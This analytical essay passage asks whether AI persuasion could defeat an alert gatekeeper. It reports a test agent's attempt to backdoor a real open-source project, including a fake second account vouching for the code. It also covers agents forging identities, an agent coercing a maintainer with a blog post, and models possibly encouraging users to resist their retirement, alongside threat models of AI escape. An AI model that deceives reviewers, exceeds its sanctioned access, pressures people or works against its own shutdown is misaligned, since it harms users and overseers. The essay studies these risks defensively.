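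One of the projects Demir looked at was a network scanner called myNetwork, where a user named miraholt31 was asking the maintainer to accept a change. Demir saw that the change contained hidden malicious code and posted a warning on the project's page. According to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story based on an interview with Demir and archived messages, miraholt31 replied that the change was harmless. A second user, apparently a German engineer called Lena Brandt, then agreed that the code was clean and pressed the maintainer to accept it.

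Demir had been right, but the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He consulted Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which supported his original conclusion. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that he ran the code in an isolated environment on his own system. He stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change for security reasons.

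One AI agent had been running both accounts, though Demir thought he had caught a human hacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was using the agent to test Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The agent had wrongly concluded that myNetwork was connected to the exercise and that getting its code into the project would help it finish. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have harmed people who used the software.

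Demir's doubts were reasonable, given what he could see. Suppose he was 90% sure that the code was malicious, and that an honest reviewer judges such questions correctly 80% of the time. If one independent reviewer disagreed with him, his confidence should fall to 69%, and if two did, to 36%. But if both objections come from the code's author, they are no stronger evidence than the author's own denial, and he should remain about 90% sure. The second account was persuasive because it seemed to belong to a disinterested user who had checked the code.

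Its comment was short. AISI published a rewritten version, which WorkOS, a software company, says is equivalent to the original in subject, length and tone. That version has four sentences, making it much shorter than the fact-filled messages that worked best in the opinion experiments. Demir could have weighed a long argument on its merits, but he had no quick way to check whether Lena Brandt existed.

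He also did not suspect that he was dealing with a machine. He told Reuters that he thought the other party was human because it was clearly lying. Orchinik and Rand tested warnings for people who knew they were talking to an AI, so those warnings might not have occurred to him. His belief that he was arguing with a hacker was probably more useful, because it gave him a reason to distrust what the accounts told him.

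### How alert the maintainer was

The maintainer was the gatekeeper, since Demir could not accept or reject the change himself. At first the maintainer had a plausible request from a stranger and no particular reason to refuse it. In his warning, Demir identified the request and explained the danger. After that, the maintainer was close to being an alert gatekeeper, who had been specifically warned, knew the software well and presumably did not want to distribute malware.

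Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it isn't known whether the agent was close to succeeding before Demir intervened, or whether the maintainer would have found the malicious code alone. It is also unclear how much of the agent's persuasion reached the maintainer. The agent posted in public and also sent private messages under invented names, but AISI could not establish whether the recipients opened them, according to *UK Cyber Test*, an account by the software security company Socket.

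The agent also had a weak case, because it was defending a false claim about code that anyone could read and run. At first it said the change contained nothing harmful, but when challenged it said the harmful part had been left in by accident after private testing. A confined AI arguing for its own release might make claims that are much harder to check.

The agent kept trying for about 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), while an AI-box game usually lasts two or three hours. But unlike a gatekeeper in the game, the maintainer didn't have to keep talking and could take as long as needed to look into the request before answering.

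### What AISI counted

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that it had not sanctioned. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions belonged to the one sustained effort that included the attempt on myNetwork, so they were not 19 separate attacks. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

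These figures count actions rather than runs, so they do not show that Mythos 5 is eight or nine times as likely to misbehave as GPT-5.6 Sol. Unsanctioned behaviour occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is also uncertain because, as The Hacker News points out, the technical report does not establish that AISI tested the two models under matching conditions.

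AISI's own choices contributed to what happened. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block hacking. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not previously thought that necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules, though agents in other runs overstepped even with the correct instructions. AISI therefore cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

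AISI nevertheless judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. It credited human vigilance with stopping the worst outcomes and noted that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. AISI did not measure a probability, but the details of the myNetwork case support its judgement. The person who gave the warning had no role in the project and was there only because he needed something for his CV.

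### What one refusal can show

A single refusal is compatible with almost any success rate. Even if maintainers in this position gave way 90% of the time, one attempt in ten would end in refusal. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in twenty give way, researchers would need 59 refusals in a row from randomly chosen maintainers, all facing the same persuader.

The refusal also came after Demir had supplied a warning and evidence, so we don't know how a maintainer without that help would have responded. The agent had chosen its target by mistake and had no reason to think this maintainer would be easy to persuade. An attacker looking for the easiest target would prefer a busy project that strangers rarely inspect.

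Many other attempts may have gone unnoticed. A member of the public challenged this one, and AISI's security staff separately detected unusual traffic from the test. If a maintainer accepts malicious code and nobody notices, the case goes unrecorded. Many maintainers presumably also turn away suspicious requests without telling anyone. The known cases, even combined, therefore can't be used to calculate a rate.

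Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher who specialises in this kind of attack, told Reuters that autonomous agents could greatly increase the scale of such attempts. An agent that can approach hundreds of maintainers succeeds if even one gives way.

### What the follow-up tests measured

AISI and Anthropic published further analyses of the incident on 23 October. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic restarted the run from a point in the record and let the model continue. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI also found that Mythos 5 often continued after learning that its target was a real person unconnected to the test.

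AISI was at first unsure how far the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people. Willison (2026), a blog post quoting the technical report, includes this caveat. The later tests make it less plausible that the agent didn't know, although Mythos 5 often reasoned that real targets were simulated. Either way, the 83% measures how readily the model starts an attack. No maintainer took part in the replays, so they provide no evidence about how people respond beyond the single refusal.

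The same is true of the tests AISI published on 28 September 2026 of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed this general type of attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

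The test took place entirely in a simulation, so no real developer had to decide whether to trust Astra. The 29.2% "completed" figure combines how often the model attempted an attack with how often the simulation allowed the attack to finish, so it is not the rate at which Astra persuaded people. If people were more suspicious than the simulation assumed, fewer attacks would succeed in practice. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking, and it warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

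Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. A company could make the same mistake if it required an AI to ask for consent and then let software, or an employee who approves everything, answer the request. The AI would then get consent without having to persuade anyone, because no one would be considering its request.

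### The maintainer an AI agent attacked for refusing

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected it. The project required a human to take responsibility for each contribution and had set this task aside for newcomers to learn on.

The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Anthropic (2026), in a survey of harmful behaviour by AI agents, describes the post as a personal attack meant to coerce him into reversing his decision. The post did not change his decision, and the agent later posted an apology. It is uncertain how much the agent's anonymous owner directed it.

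Shambaugh had no warning that a refusal might lead to a public attack, but he was otherwise well placed to refuse. He knew the software, and he had a rule that applied to the request however good the code was. Even if the agent had proved that its change made the program faster, he would have had no reason to accept it, so he didn't need to win an argument with the agent or investigate its claims. The dispute lasted only days.

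The post tried to make the consequences of refusing worse, but gave little reason to think the refusal was wrong. The rules of the AI-box game forbid this kind of real-world threat, so the game cannot show how well gatekeepers would withstand it. Shambaugh's refusal doesn't show this either, because the threat may affect other people more. A maintainer who has read about the attack knows that refusing an agent could lead to a public quarrel under her own name, and she may accept a doubtful change to avoid one.

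A rule about AI contributions also works only if maintainers can recognise them. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent called Kai Gritun that was building a reputation by proposing changes to many projects, without disclosing on GitHub that it was an AI. The projects' maintainers could not have applied a rule like Matplotlib's unless they had found out some other way.

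### The persona that won a maintainer's trust

Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a set of free tools for compressing files. In 2021 the project depended largely on one volunteer, Lasse Collin. That October, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a first small improvement, then many more over the next two years, most of them useful.

In the spring of 2022, other accounts with little or no history online began to complain on the project's mailing list. They said Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that his ability to work on the project had been limited, partly by long-term mental health problems, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. Investigators suspect that the same people ran these accounts and Jia Tan's, but nobody has publicly established who they were.

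By the end of 2022, about 14 months after Jia Tan's first contribution, Collin had given the persona direct access to change the project's code. Jia Tan prepared a release of the software in March 2023 and put out a version with a hidden backdoor in February 2024, about 28 months after the first contribution. The backdoor could have given whoever held the right key control of many computers running Linux.

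Collin was an expert on this code, probably the leading one. But he had no warning, and he had good reasons to say yes. He needed help, and Jia Tan had supplied it reliably for months. No single request revealed what the persona wanted. Collin had to decide whether to trust a colleague who had done good work, and based on the work alone, trusting him was sensible. Jia Tan deceived him about who he was and what he would do later, and Collin's knowledge of the code was of very little help in judging either.

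The complaints worked much as Lena Brandt's comment did, by making one party's wish look like the opinion of several people. But in Collin's case, no outsider questioned whether the people were independent.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by accident. While testing another program, he noticed that logins took about half a second longer than usual and used more processing power than they should. He traced the cause to XZ Utils and disclosed it on 29 March 2024, before the new version had reached most stable releases of Linux. Freund had never been a target of the persuasion. He found the problem by measuring what the software did, so Jia Tan's good reputation did not affect what he found.

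People appear to have run Jia Tan, a false identity kept up for two years for one attack. TechNadu suggests an AI account can follow a slightly similar pattern much faster, as Kai Gritun did by contributing to many projects in a short time. That report does not describe an attack by Kai Gritun, and a burst of contributions may win less trust than years of steady work. But an AI could maintain hundreds of long-running false identities at once, which few criminal groups could afford to hire people to do.

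### The employee who was right to be suspicious

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering company, received an emailed request for help with a confidential transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. The employee suspected the email was fraudulent.

The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video call that seemed to include the chief financial officer and several colleagues the employee recognised. All of them were fakes, and Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had used AI to make them from existing recordings. The call removed the employee's doubts, and the employee sent about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) in 15 transfers to accounts the fraudsters controlled. About a week after the first message, the employee asked the company's head office about the transaction and learned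 that it was a fraud.

This case is the clearest example of a target who began with the right suspicion and lost it. The employee had concluded without being told that the message was false, which is nearly as useful as a specific warning. The employee had a strong reason to protect the company's money, but also a motive to comply, because finance staff are supposed to carry out legitimate instructions from senior managers and querying an urgent one can be awkward.

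The employee presumably knew a good deal about payments but much less about forged video. In early 2024, few people had heard of a fake meeting with several participants, so a call that showed familiar faces seemed like good evidence. If the police were right that the fraudsters had prepared the material beforehand, an unexpected question might have exposed them, though a fraudster using later technology could probably answer one.

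In the Arup fraud, AI made the false evidence, but people planned the scheme and chose the arguments. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI can find the right words for a particular target. It shows more clearly that a suspicious person may give in when someone forges the evidence that would normally settle her doubts.

### Checking by a route the persuader does not control

Demir and the Arup employee were both right to be suspicious, but other people seemed to confirm that their suspicions were wrong. Demir sought further evidence by running the code, and the employee sought it in a video call that the fraudsters had arranged. A check is independent only if the persuader cannot control its result. Calling the chief financial officer on a number from the company's directory would have met that standard.

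| Case | Was the target warned? | Motivated to refuse? | Expert? | How long it lasted | Role of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| myNetwork maintainer, 2026 | Yes, by a student partway through | Presumably, once warned | Yes | About 34 hours | A student's checks supported the refusal |
| Matplotlib maintainer, 2026 | Not about the attack | Yes, by a project rule | Yes | Days | Not needed |
| XZ Utils maintainer, 2021–2024 | No | No, he needed help | Yes | About 28 months | An outsider found the backdoor after release |
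| Arup employee, 2024 | No, but suspicious at first | Yes, but also expected to follow instructions | In payments, not in forged video | About a week | Head office exposed the fraud after payment |

The Arup employee eventually made an independent check, which immediately revealed the deception. It came too late because the employee no longer saw a need to check when the money was due. Telling staff to check whenever they feel suspicious doesn't solve this problem, because employees who have been successfully deceived don't feel suspicious.

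Suppose a forged request deceives an employee 20% of the time, and a call to head office would expose 90% of forgeries. If the company requires that call before every large payment, the fraud succeeds only 2% of the time, even though employees are no better at recognising forgeries. If employees call only when they have doubts, those who have been deceived never call, and the fraud still succeeds 20% of the time.

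A second person can provide the check, as Demir did for the maintainer, but only by looking at evidence he found himself. Lena Brandt appeared to be a second reviewer but was the persuader using another name. A two-person approval rule has the same weakness if the persuader can pose as one of the two. Meeting a colleague in person is harder to fake than a comment from an unfamiliar account, and it takes little effort in an office.

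Of Demir's two checks, running the code was the more independent, because the agent could not easily hide what the code did. But running it carried a risk. Willison describes a diagram in AISI's technical report that shows the agent briefly gaining access to the isolated environment where a suspicious outsider tested the code. If Demir had tested it on his ordinary computer, he might have confirmed his suspicion but given the agent access to that computer.

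Asking Claude was useful because the agent could not take part in that conversation. But an attacker's material can mislead a chatbot that reads it, and the same agent had left hidden instructions for AI coding tools elsewhere on GitHub. Claude and the agent also came from the same company, and related models may have similar blind spots. Neither problem stopped Claude from helping Demir, but a reviewer who relied only on an AI's opinion would take a larger risk than he did.

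Independent checks work best for narrow questions, such as whether a manager sent a message or what a piece of code does. They would have helped Collin less. He could have asked Jia Tan for proof of identity, but many open-source contributors use pseudonyms for innocent reasons, and a real name would not have revealed the plan. A second maintainer who examined every release might have found the backdoor, but Collin had nobody to do that work, which was also why he had needed Jia Tan.

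## Cases in which no alert gatekeeper had to be beaten

A confined AI does not have to persuade the security officer if it can get out another way. It could persuade a colleague who has not been warned, win over enough of the public that her employer orders her to connect the computer, or exploit a software fault without persuading anyone. On this view, persuading an alert gatekeeper is the wrong test, because a capable AI would bypass her, perhaps through someone like Yudkowsky's night janitor.

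### The engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was a person

Blake Lemoine had worked at Google for about seven years when he concluded that LaMDA, a language model the company had built for conversation, was sentient. He belonged to Google's Responsible AI group and had started talking with LaMDA in autumn 2021 to test it for hate speech. According to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022), his concerns grew after the model began producing replies about its rights and personhood.

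*LaMDA Comes Alive*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Lemoine transcribed nine conversations, submitted an argument that LaMDA was sentient, and spoke to a member of the US House Judiciary Committee about what he saw as its mistreatment. A lawyer also became involved. Google said Lemoine had tried to hire one. Lodewick (2022), in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, reported him as saying that LaMDA had asked him to find an attorney and he had only made the introduction.

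His supervisor dismissed the claim. Google put him on paid leave on 6 June 2022 for breaching confidentiality and fired him that July. The company said it had investigated his claims and found them baseless. Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that researchers elsewhere were nearly unanimous that he was wrong.

Google also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. If that is correct, the model convinced fewer than one in a hundred of the staff who used it. This is only a rough guide to its persuasiveness, because many of those colleagues may have had short conversations about other things, and anyone who privately half agreed with Lemoine had good reason to keep quiet after seeing what happened to him.

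Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a computer program. He told the Washington Post that if he hadn't known, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who knew physics. But he had come to look for hateful language, and nobody had warned him that the model might change his mind about something else or told him to resist if it did. His engineering expertise also didn't equip him to judge whether LaMDA was sentient. An engineer can run code to see whether it is malicious, but no accepted test shows whether a program has feelings. Bloomberg's *Google Suspends Engineer Who Claimed AI Bot Had Become Sentient* (2022) reports that he reached his conclusion "in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist".

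Nothing suggests that LaMDA had a plan. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) uses the case as an example of inadvertent persuasion, since Google did not intend to convince anyone that the model was sentient. In one transcript, LaMDA described itself as a person and said it feared being turned off. A model trained on human writing can easily produce such replies when the conversation turns to consciousness and rights, whether or not they serve any aim of its own.

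Lemoine did not have the authority to release LaMDA or to change how Google treated it, so his conversion changed very little for the model. He could, however, disclose confidential transcripts without anyone's approval. An employee with similar beliefs and wider access might copy the model or pass on its messages. Anyone who talks with a confined AI is therefore a gatekeeper for whatever they could do alone, and a company that trains only the person authorized to release the AI leaves the others unprepared.

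### The users who brought back GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman's question-and-answer session about GPT-5 on Reddit quickly filled with complaints, and customers were cancelling subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025). OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days.

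In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it, for example at work. Some users had given it a name and mourned it as a friend. Others had built a business routine around its quirks and lost it without notice.

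The way OpenAI withdrew the model also seems to have mattered. Just over half of the posts that used words such as "forced" also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of the other posts. But only 31 posts used such words, and all 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so they may not represent the many users who said nothing in public.

Wu's larger collection covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages, published between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 29% mentioned the rights of users. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, classified the posts, and these shares are provisional because Wu has not finished checking the classification.

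The users' effect on the executives is unusually well documented. OpenAI (2026) says that it brought GPT-4o back after hearing from some paying users who needed more time to change how they worked and who preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman admitted the company had underestimated how much these qualities mattered to people, but still thought GPT-5 performed better in most ways. So the executives reversed their decision because they had learned that withdrawing GPT-4o had greater drawbacks than they expected, not because they had changed their minds about which model was better.

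A small minority can impose a cost of that kind. Suppose a company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and 1% of them cancel because it withdraws a model. It loses $2 million a month. If keeping the model available costs $1 million a month, the company is better off restoring it, even if the other 99% don't care. Even if everyone who cancelled had become 80 points more attached to the model on a 100-point scale, the average across all subscribers would have risen by only 0.8 points, too little to predict that the company would reverse its decision.

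### The retirement that went ahead

OpenAI kept control of GPT-4o. Roth reports in *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5* that when the company restored the model, Altman said it would watch usage to decide how long to keep offering it. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. It also made its newer models warmer and easier to customise.

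On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. The company said that the improvements users had asked for were now in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure probably understates how popular the model was among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

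Posting under the campaign's hashtag peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than in August, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The number of protest posts is therefore a poor measure of pressure. In August, OpenAI had surprised its customers and had no replacement that satisfied the protesters. By February, it had given notice, most people had moved to newer models, and those who remained could probably do the company less financial harm. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users responded by building their own versions of the model.

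The protest delayed the retirement by about six months. It may have had a more lasting effect on later models, since OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The executives who gave way in August were not alert gatekeepers. They knew GPT-4o well, but they had not prepared for a campaign to bring it back, and restoring it was easy to do and to undo. They had some reason to refuse. In April 2025 OpenAI had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and the company has listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. But the executives had no standing commitment to keep the model offline, and bringing back a product that millions of people had used for over a year is a much smaller step than releasing a system they believed to be dangerous.

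### Whether the model sought its own return

The public record shows that users became attached to GPT-4o and protested, and that OpenAI responded. Some commentators suspect that more happened. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its withdrawal. That could happen without the model aiming for it, just as people may campaign to save a local café.

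For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched Reddit for accounts whose owners had come to post mainly on behalf of a chatbot character, often one that claimed to be conscious. These users published its manifestos, campaigned for AI rights and shared prompts for producing similar characters in other people's chats. Most cases seemed to have started with GPT-4o. Lopez at first thought it was luck that the model had hit on a tactic that brought it back, but later became less sure. Lopez still thinks the behaviour most likely emerged mostly without malicious intent.

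This is weak evidence that GPT-4o sought its own return. Lopez looked for striking cases, so the collection can't show how common they were or how much they contributed to the August protest. Most of the posts also give little indication of whether the user or the model first raised an idea. A user who asks a chatbot to write a petition will usually get one. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch, so a moving text about the model's end may only mean that someone asked for it.

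*Persona Parasitology* argues that no plan is needed, because patterns of text that lead people to repeat them will spread, as a catchy rumour does, whatever the character expressing them seems to intend. Something similar could happen to the models themselves. If companies keep the models that customers fight for, and design later ones to have the same appeal, models that inspire attachment will become more common even if none of them tries to survive. One reversal and two adjusted successors are too little evidence to establish such a trend, but companies do have an incentive to make these choices.

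### What going round the gatekeeper proves

In 2026, AI agents also reached external computer systems through technical openings, without persuading a gatekeeper. Together with the cases of the janitor and the convinced insider, these incidents show that a gatekeeper who stands firm is not enough to keep an AI confined.

Measuring only how firmly a gatekeeper refuses can miss nearly all of the risk that an AI will get out. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of persuading the security officer and, independently, a 20% chance of getting out by some other route. Its total chance of getting out is 1 − (0.99 × 0.80), or 20.8%. Training that made the officer impossible to persuade would lower this only to 20%. Cutting the chance of escape by other routes to 1% would lower it to about 2%, even if the officer were no harder to persuade.

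But the 20% is not evidence about the 1%. Lemoine had not been warned or told to resist, OpenAI's executives were responding to customers, and a software fault involves no persuasion. The escape argument claims that some conversation would lead an alert gatekeeper to release an AI, and none of these cases makes that more likely. People who defend the claim sometimes respond to challenges by citing the other routes, which are a good reason to doubt confinement but support a different argument.

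The gatekeeper still matters despite this objection. As designers repair faults and limit what each employee can do alone, her decision accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk. In the example, once the risk from the other routes is down to 1%, her decision accounts for about half of the total.

### When public opinion becomes pressure on a gatekeeper

An officer who would never choose to release the AI may still have to obey her employer. If customers or voters persuade the employer to order the release, she can authorise it without having changed her mind, so her alertness no longer protects anything. Safety then depends on how well the people above her can withstand pressure, and they may be less prepared than she is.

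Most shifts in opinion never affect a decision. To affect one, the people who change their minds have to do something the decision-maker cares about, such as cancelling a subscription, voting or resigning, while the decision is still open. The average effects in the large persuasion experiments mostly faded within months, so a single conversation may not be enough. Attachment built up over a year of daily use probably gives people a stronger reason to act. Burtell and Woodside point out that an AI could use the familiarity from a long relationship with a user to persuade them.

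Even people who act will fail if giving way would hurt the decision-maker more than refusing. Restoring a chatbot uses some of a company's computing power. Releasing a system that its own engineers consider dangerous could ruin the company, so that should take far more pressure. A government can make giving way worse for the decision-maker through fines or by making executives personally liable.

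Pressure can also be fake. Burtell and Woodside warn that automated accounts could make an idea seem far more popular than it is. An AI might use them to frighten a company into a decision without persuading any of its customers, much as the agent in the open-source case invented a second user. Cancellations and recorded usage are harder to fake than posts, so executives have good reason to wait for those figures before responding.

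Showing that an AI had put pressure on a gatekeeper through the public would take evidence about both the public and the decision. A company could test whether a model's behaviour causes people to defend it by randomly giving some customers a warmer version and others a cooler one for several months, then withdrawing both and counting the cancellations and complaints in each group. To find out whether the protest changed the decision, investigators would need internal records of what the executives had planned and why they changed course. Comparing the case with similar withdrawals that drew little protest would also help. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's explanation is good evidence that the protest changed the decision, but only users' accounts link the protest to the model's behaviour.

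Whether the AI intended any of this is a separate question, best investigated in private conversations. Investigators could check whether the model brought up its own withdrawal unprompted and urged people to act, and whether it did so more often than other models in comparable conversations. They could also tell only some copies of a model that it was about to be withdrawn, then compare how often the two groups encouraged users to protest. A clear difference would show that the prospect of withdrawal changed what the model said to users, which counting public posts cannot establish.

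## Whether tailoring and greater capability would break an alert target

The escape argument is about an AI more capable than any that researchers have tested. Applying today's results to that AI requires three extrapolations: from current models to much more capable ones, from survey participants to a guard who intends to refuse, and from a changed opinion to an act that breaks her orders. A measured trend helps only with the first, and only for models not far beyond the tested range.

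A future AI could be more dangerous to the security officer because it knows more about her or because it is more persuasive in general. Researchers have studied both possibilities, mostly with targets who had no reason to resist.

### Why knowing the target should matter

An election campaign can do well with a message that persuades many people but not everyone, but a persuader with a single target needs a message that works on her. Suppose there are five arguments for releasing an AI, and each would persuade a different fifth of guards. A persuader that always uses the same argument succeeds with 20% of guards, while one that knows which argument works on each guard succeeds with all of them. But if the same argument is best for every guard, tailoring doesn't help.

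As before, *p(g, m)* is the probability that gatekeeper *g* releases the AI after conversation *m*. The most that tailoring can add to the average success rate is

*E*[max over *m* of *p(g, m)*] − max over *m* of *E*[*p(g, m)*],

where *E* is the mean over gatekeepers. The left-hand term lets the persuader choose the best conversation for each gatekeeper, while the right-hand term makes it hold the same conversation with everyone. If an experiment finds no gain from tailoring, people may respond alike, the persuader may have had the wrong information about them, or it may have used good information badly.

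### Tailoring with personal data

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write short messages on four political issues, some tailored to as many as nine facts about the reader. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and the best generic messages by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding more facts about the reader had no detectable effect.

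Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a policy may not depend much on who is reading it, or that GPT-4 had a mistaken or stereotyped idea of what different groups believe. Later that year, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with their critics that the result does not show that AI tailoring is ineffective. They had tested one model and one way of instructing it, and expected other methods to do better.

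Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seemed to have found such a method in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people defend an assigned side in a ten-minute debate against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of increasing agreement with its side than a human opponent who lacked them. Without them, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents who saw the facts did no better than those who didn't.

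The paper originally reported that the personal facts had significantly improved GPT-4's performance. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error behind that claim in *Author Correction*. They estimate that the facts raised GPT-4's odds by 49%, with a margin of error from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. The experiment is therefore compatible with either a large benefit from tailoring or none.

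In these debates, people who argued for an assigned side tended to agree with it more afterward, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with personal facts about them. A gatekeeper who has to state her reasons for refusing might also become firmer, though perhaps not against an opponent that has such facts about her.

The most precise estimate of tailoring's effect comes from the *Science* study of 19 language models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models each participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and in some versions also trained the models on personal data. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no tailoring method added more than 1 point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, calls the evidence mixed because some studies found gains of about 3 points and others found little or none.

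A participant's own reasons should help a persuader more than her age or political party, so the small gain in the Science study is good evidence that tailoring adds little to ordinary political persuasion. It is weaker evidence about the officer. A good argument for a housing policy may convince many different people, but the officer might break an order because of a debt, a sick child or a grievance against her employer, and none of these experiments gave the persuader that kind of information.

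### Finding out what the target wants

Moore, Cooper and colleagues came closer to testing targeted persuasion in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). They studied whether a persuader can work out what a target knows and wants, then use that to change her decision. The persuader succeeded if the target chose the persuader's preferred option.

The target had to choose one of three proposals, for example on AI policy, each of which affected three things, such as safety, development speed and public trust. The persuader knew all nine effects, but the target did not know four of them. At first she preferred a proposal the persuader did not want. Learning two particular effects would make her prefer the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would make her prefer the third. The persuader therefore had to reveal those two effects without revealing all four.

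In some games the persuader saw what the target knew and wanted, and in others it had to find out by talking to her. The AI persuader was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025.

| Target | Persuader | Success when shown the target's knowledge and preferences | Success when these were hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| Computer program | Human | 22% | 29% |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 66% | 51% |
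| People with assigned preferences | Human | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 94% | 43% |
| People with their own preferences | Human | 54% | 37% |

The program always chose the proposal that best fitted its preferences, based on the facts it had received. It treated every fact as true and answered questions truthfully, but it offered no information unprompted, and rhetoric had no effect on it. When o3 had to discover the program's preferences, it did no better than a persuader disclosing facts at random. The model asked fewer questions per game than human persuaders (4.7 compared with 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts (5.3 compared with 2.5).

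o3 persuaded people much more easily than it persuaded the program. When people's assigned preferences were hidden, o3 asked about their knowledge or preferences only 0.4 times per game and still won about half the games. Moore and colleagues suggest that people volunteer useful information and respond to persuasion that would not work on the program. An AI can therefore persuade people without being good at finding out what they think.

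With people who had their own preferences, o3's success rate was more than twice as high when it could see those preferences. But that comparison rests on only 18 games with the information and 23 without it. It also excluded many games in which the target's first choice did not match her stated preferences, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed this rule. The benefit of seeing the target's preferences is therefore clear only when the target is the program.

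The officer could copy some of the program's strengths by volunteering nothing and ignoring charm. She could also refuse to answer questions and doubt what she heard, which the program could not do. An AI that questioned people as poorly as o3 would learn little from her, unless someone gave it her emails or personnel file. Keeping such records from a confined AI takes little effort, so it is worth doing even though the evidence that tailoring works is mixed.

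Later models may not share o3's weakness. OpenAI's earlier o1-preview also failed this test, so the improvement in general reasoning between the two models did not fix the problem. But developers could train models directly to ask good questions.

### Persuasion as models grow

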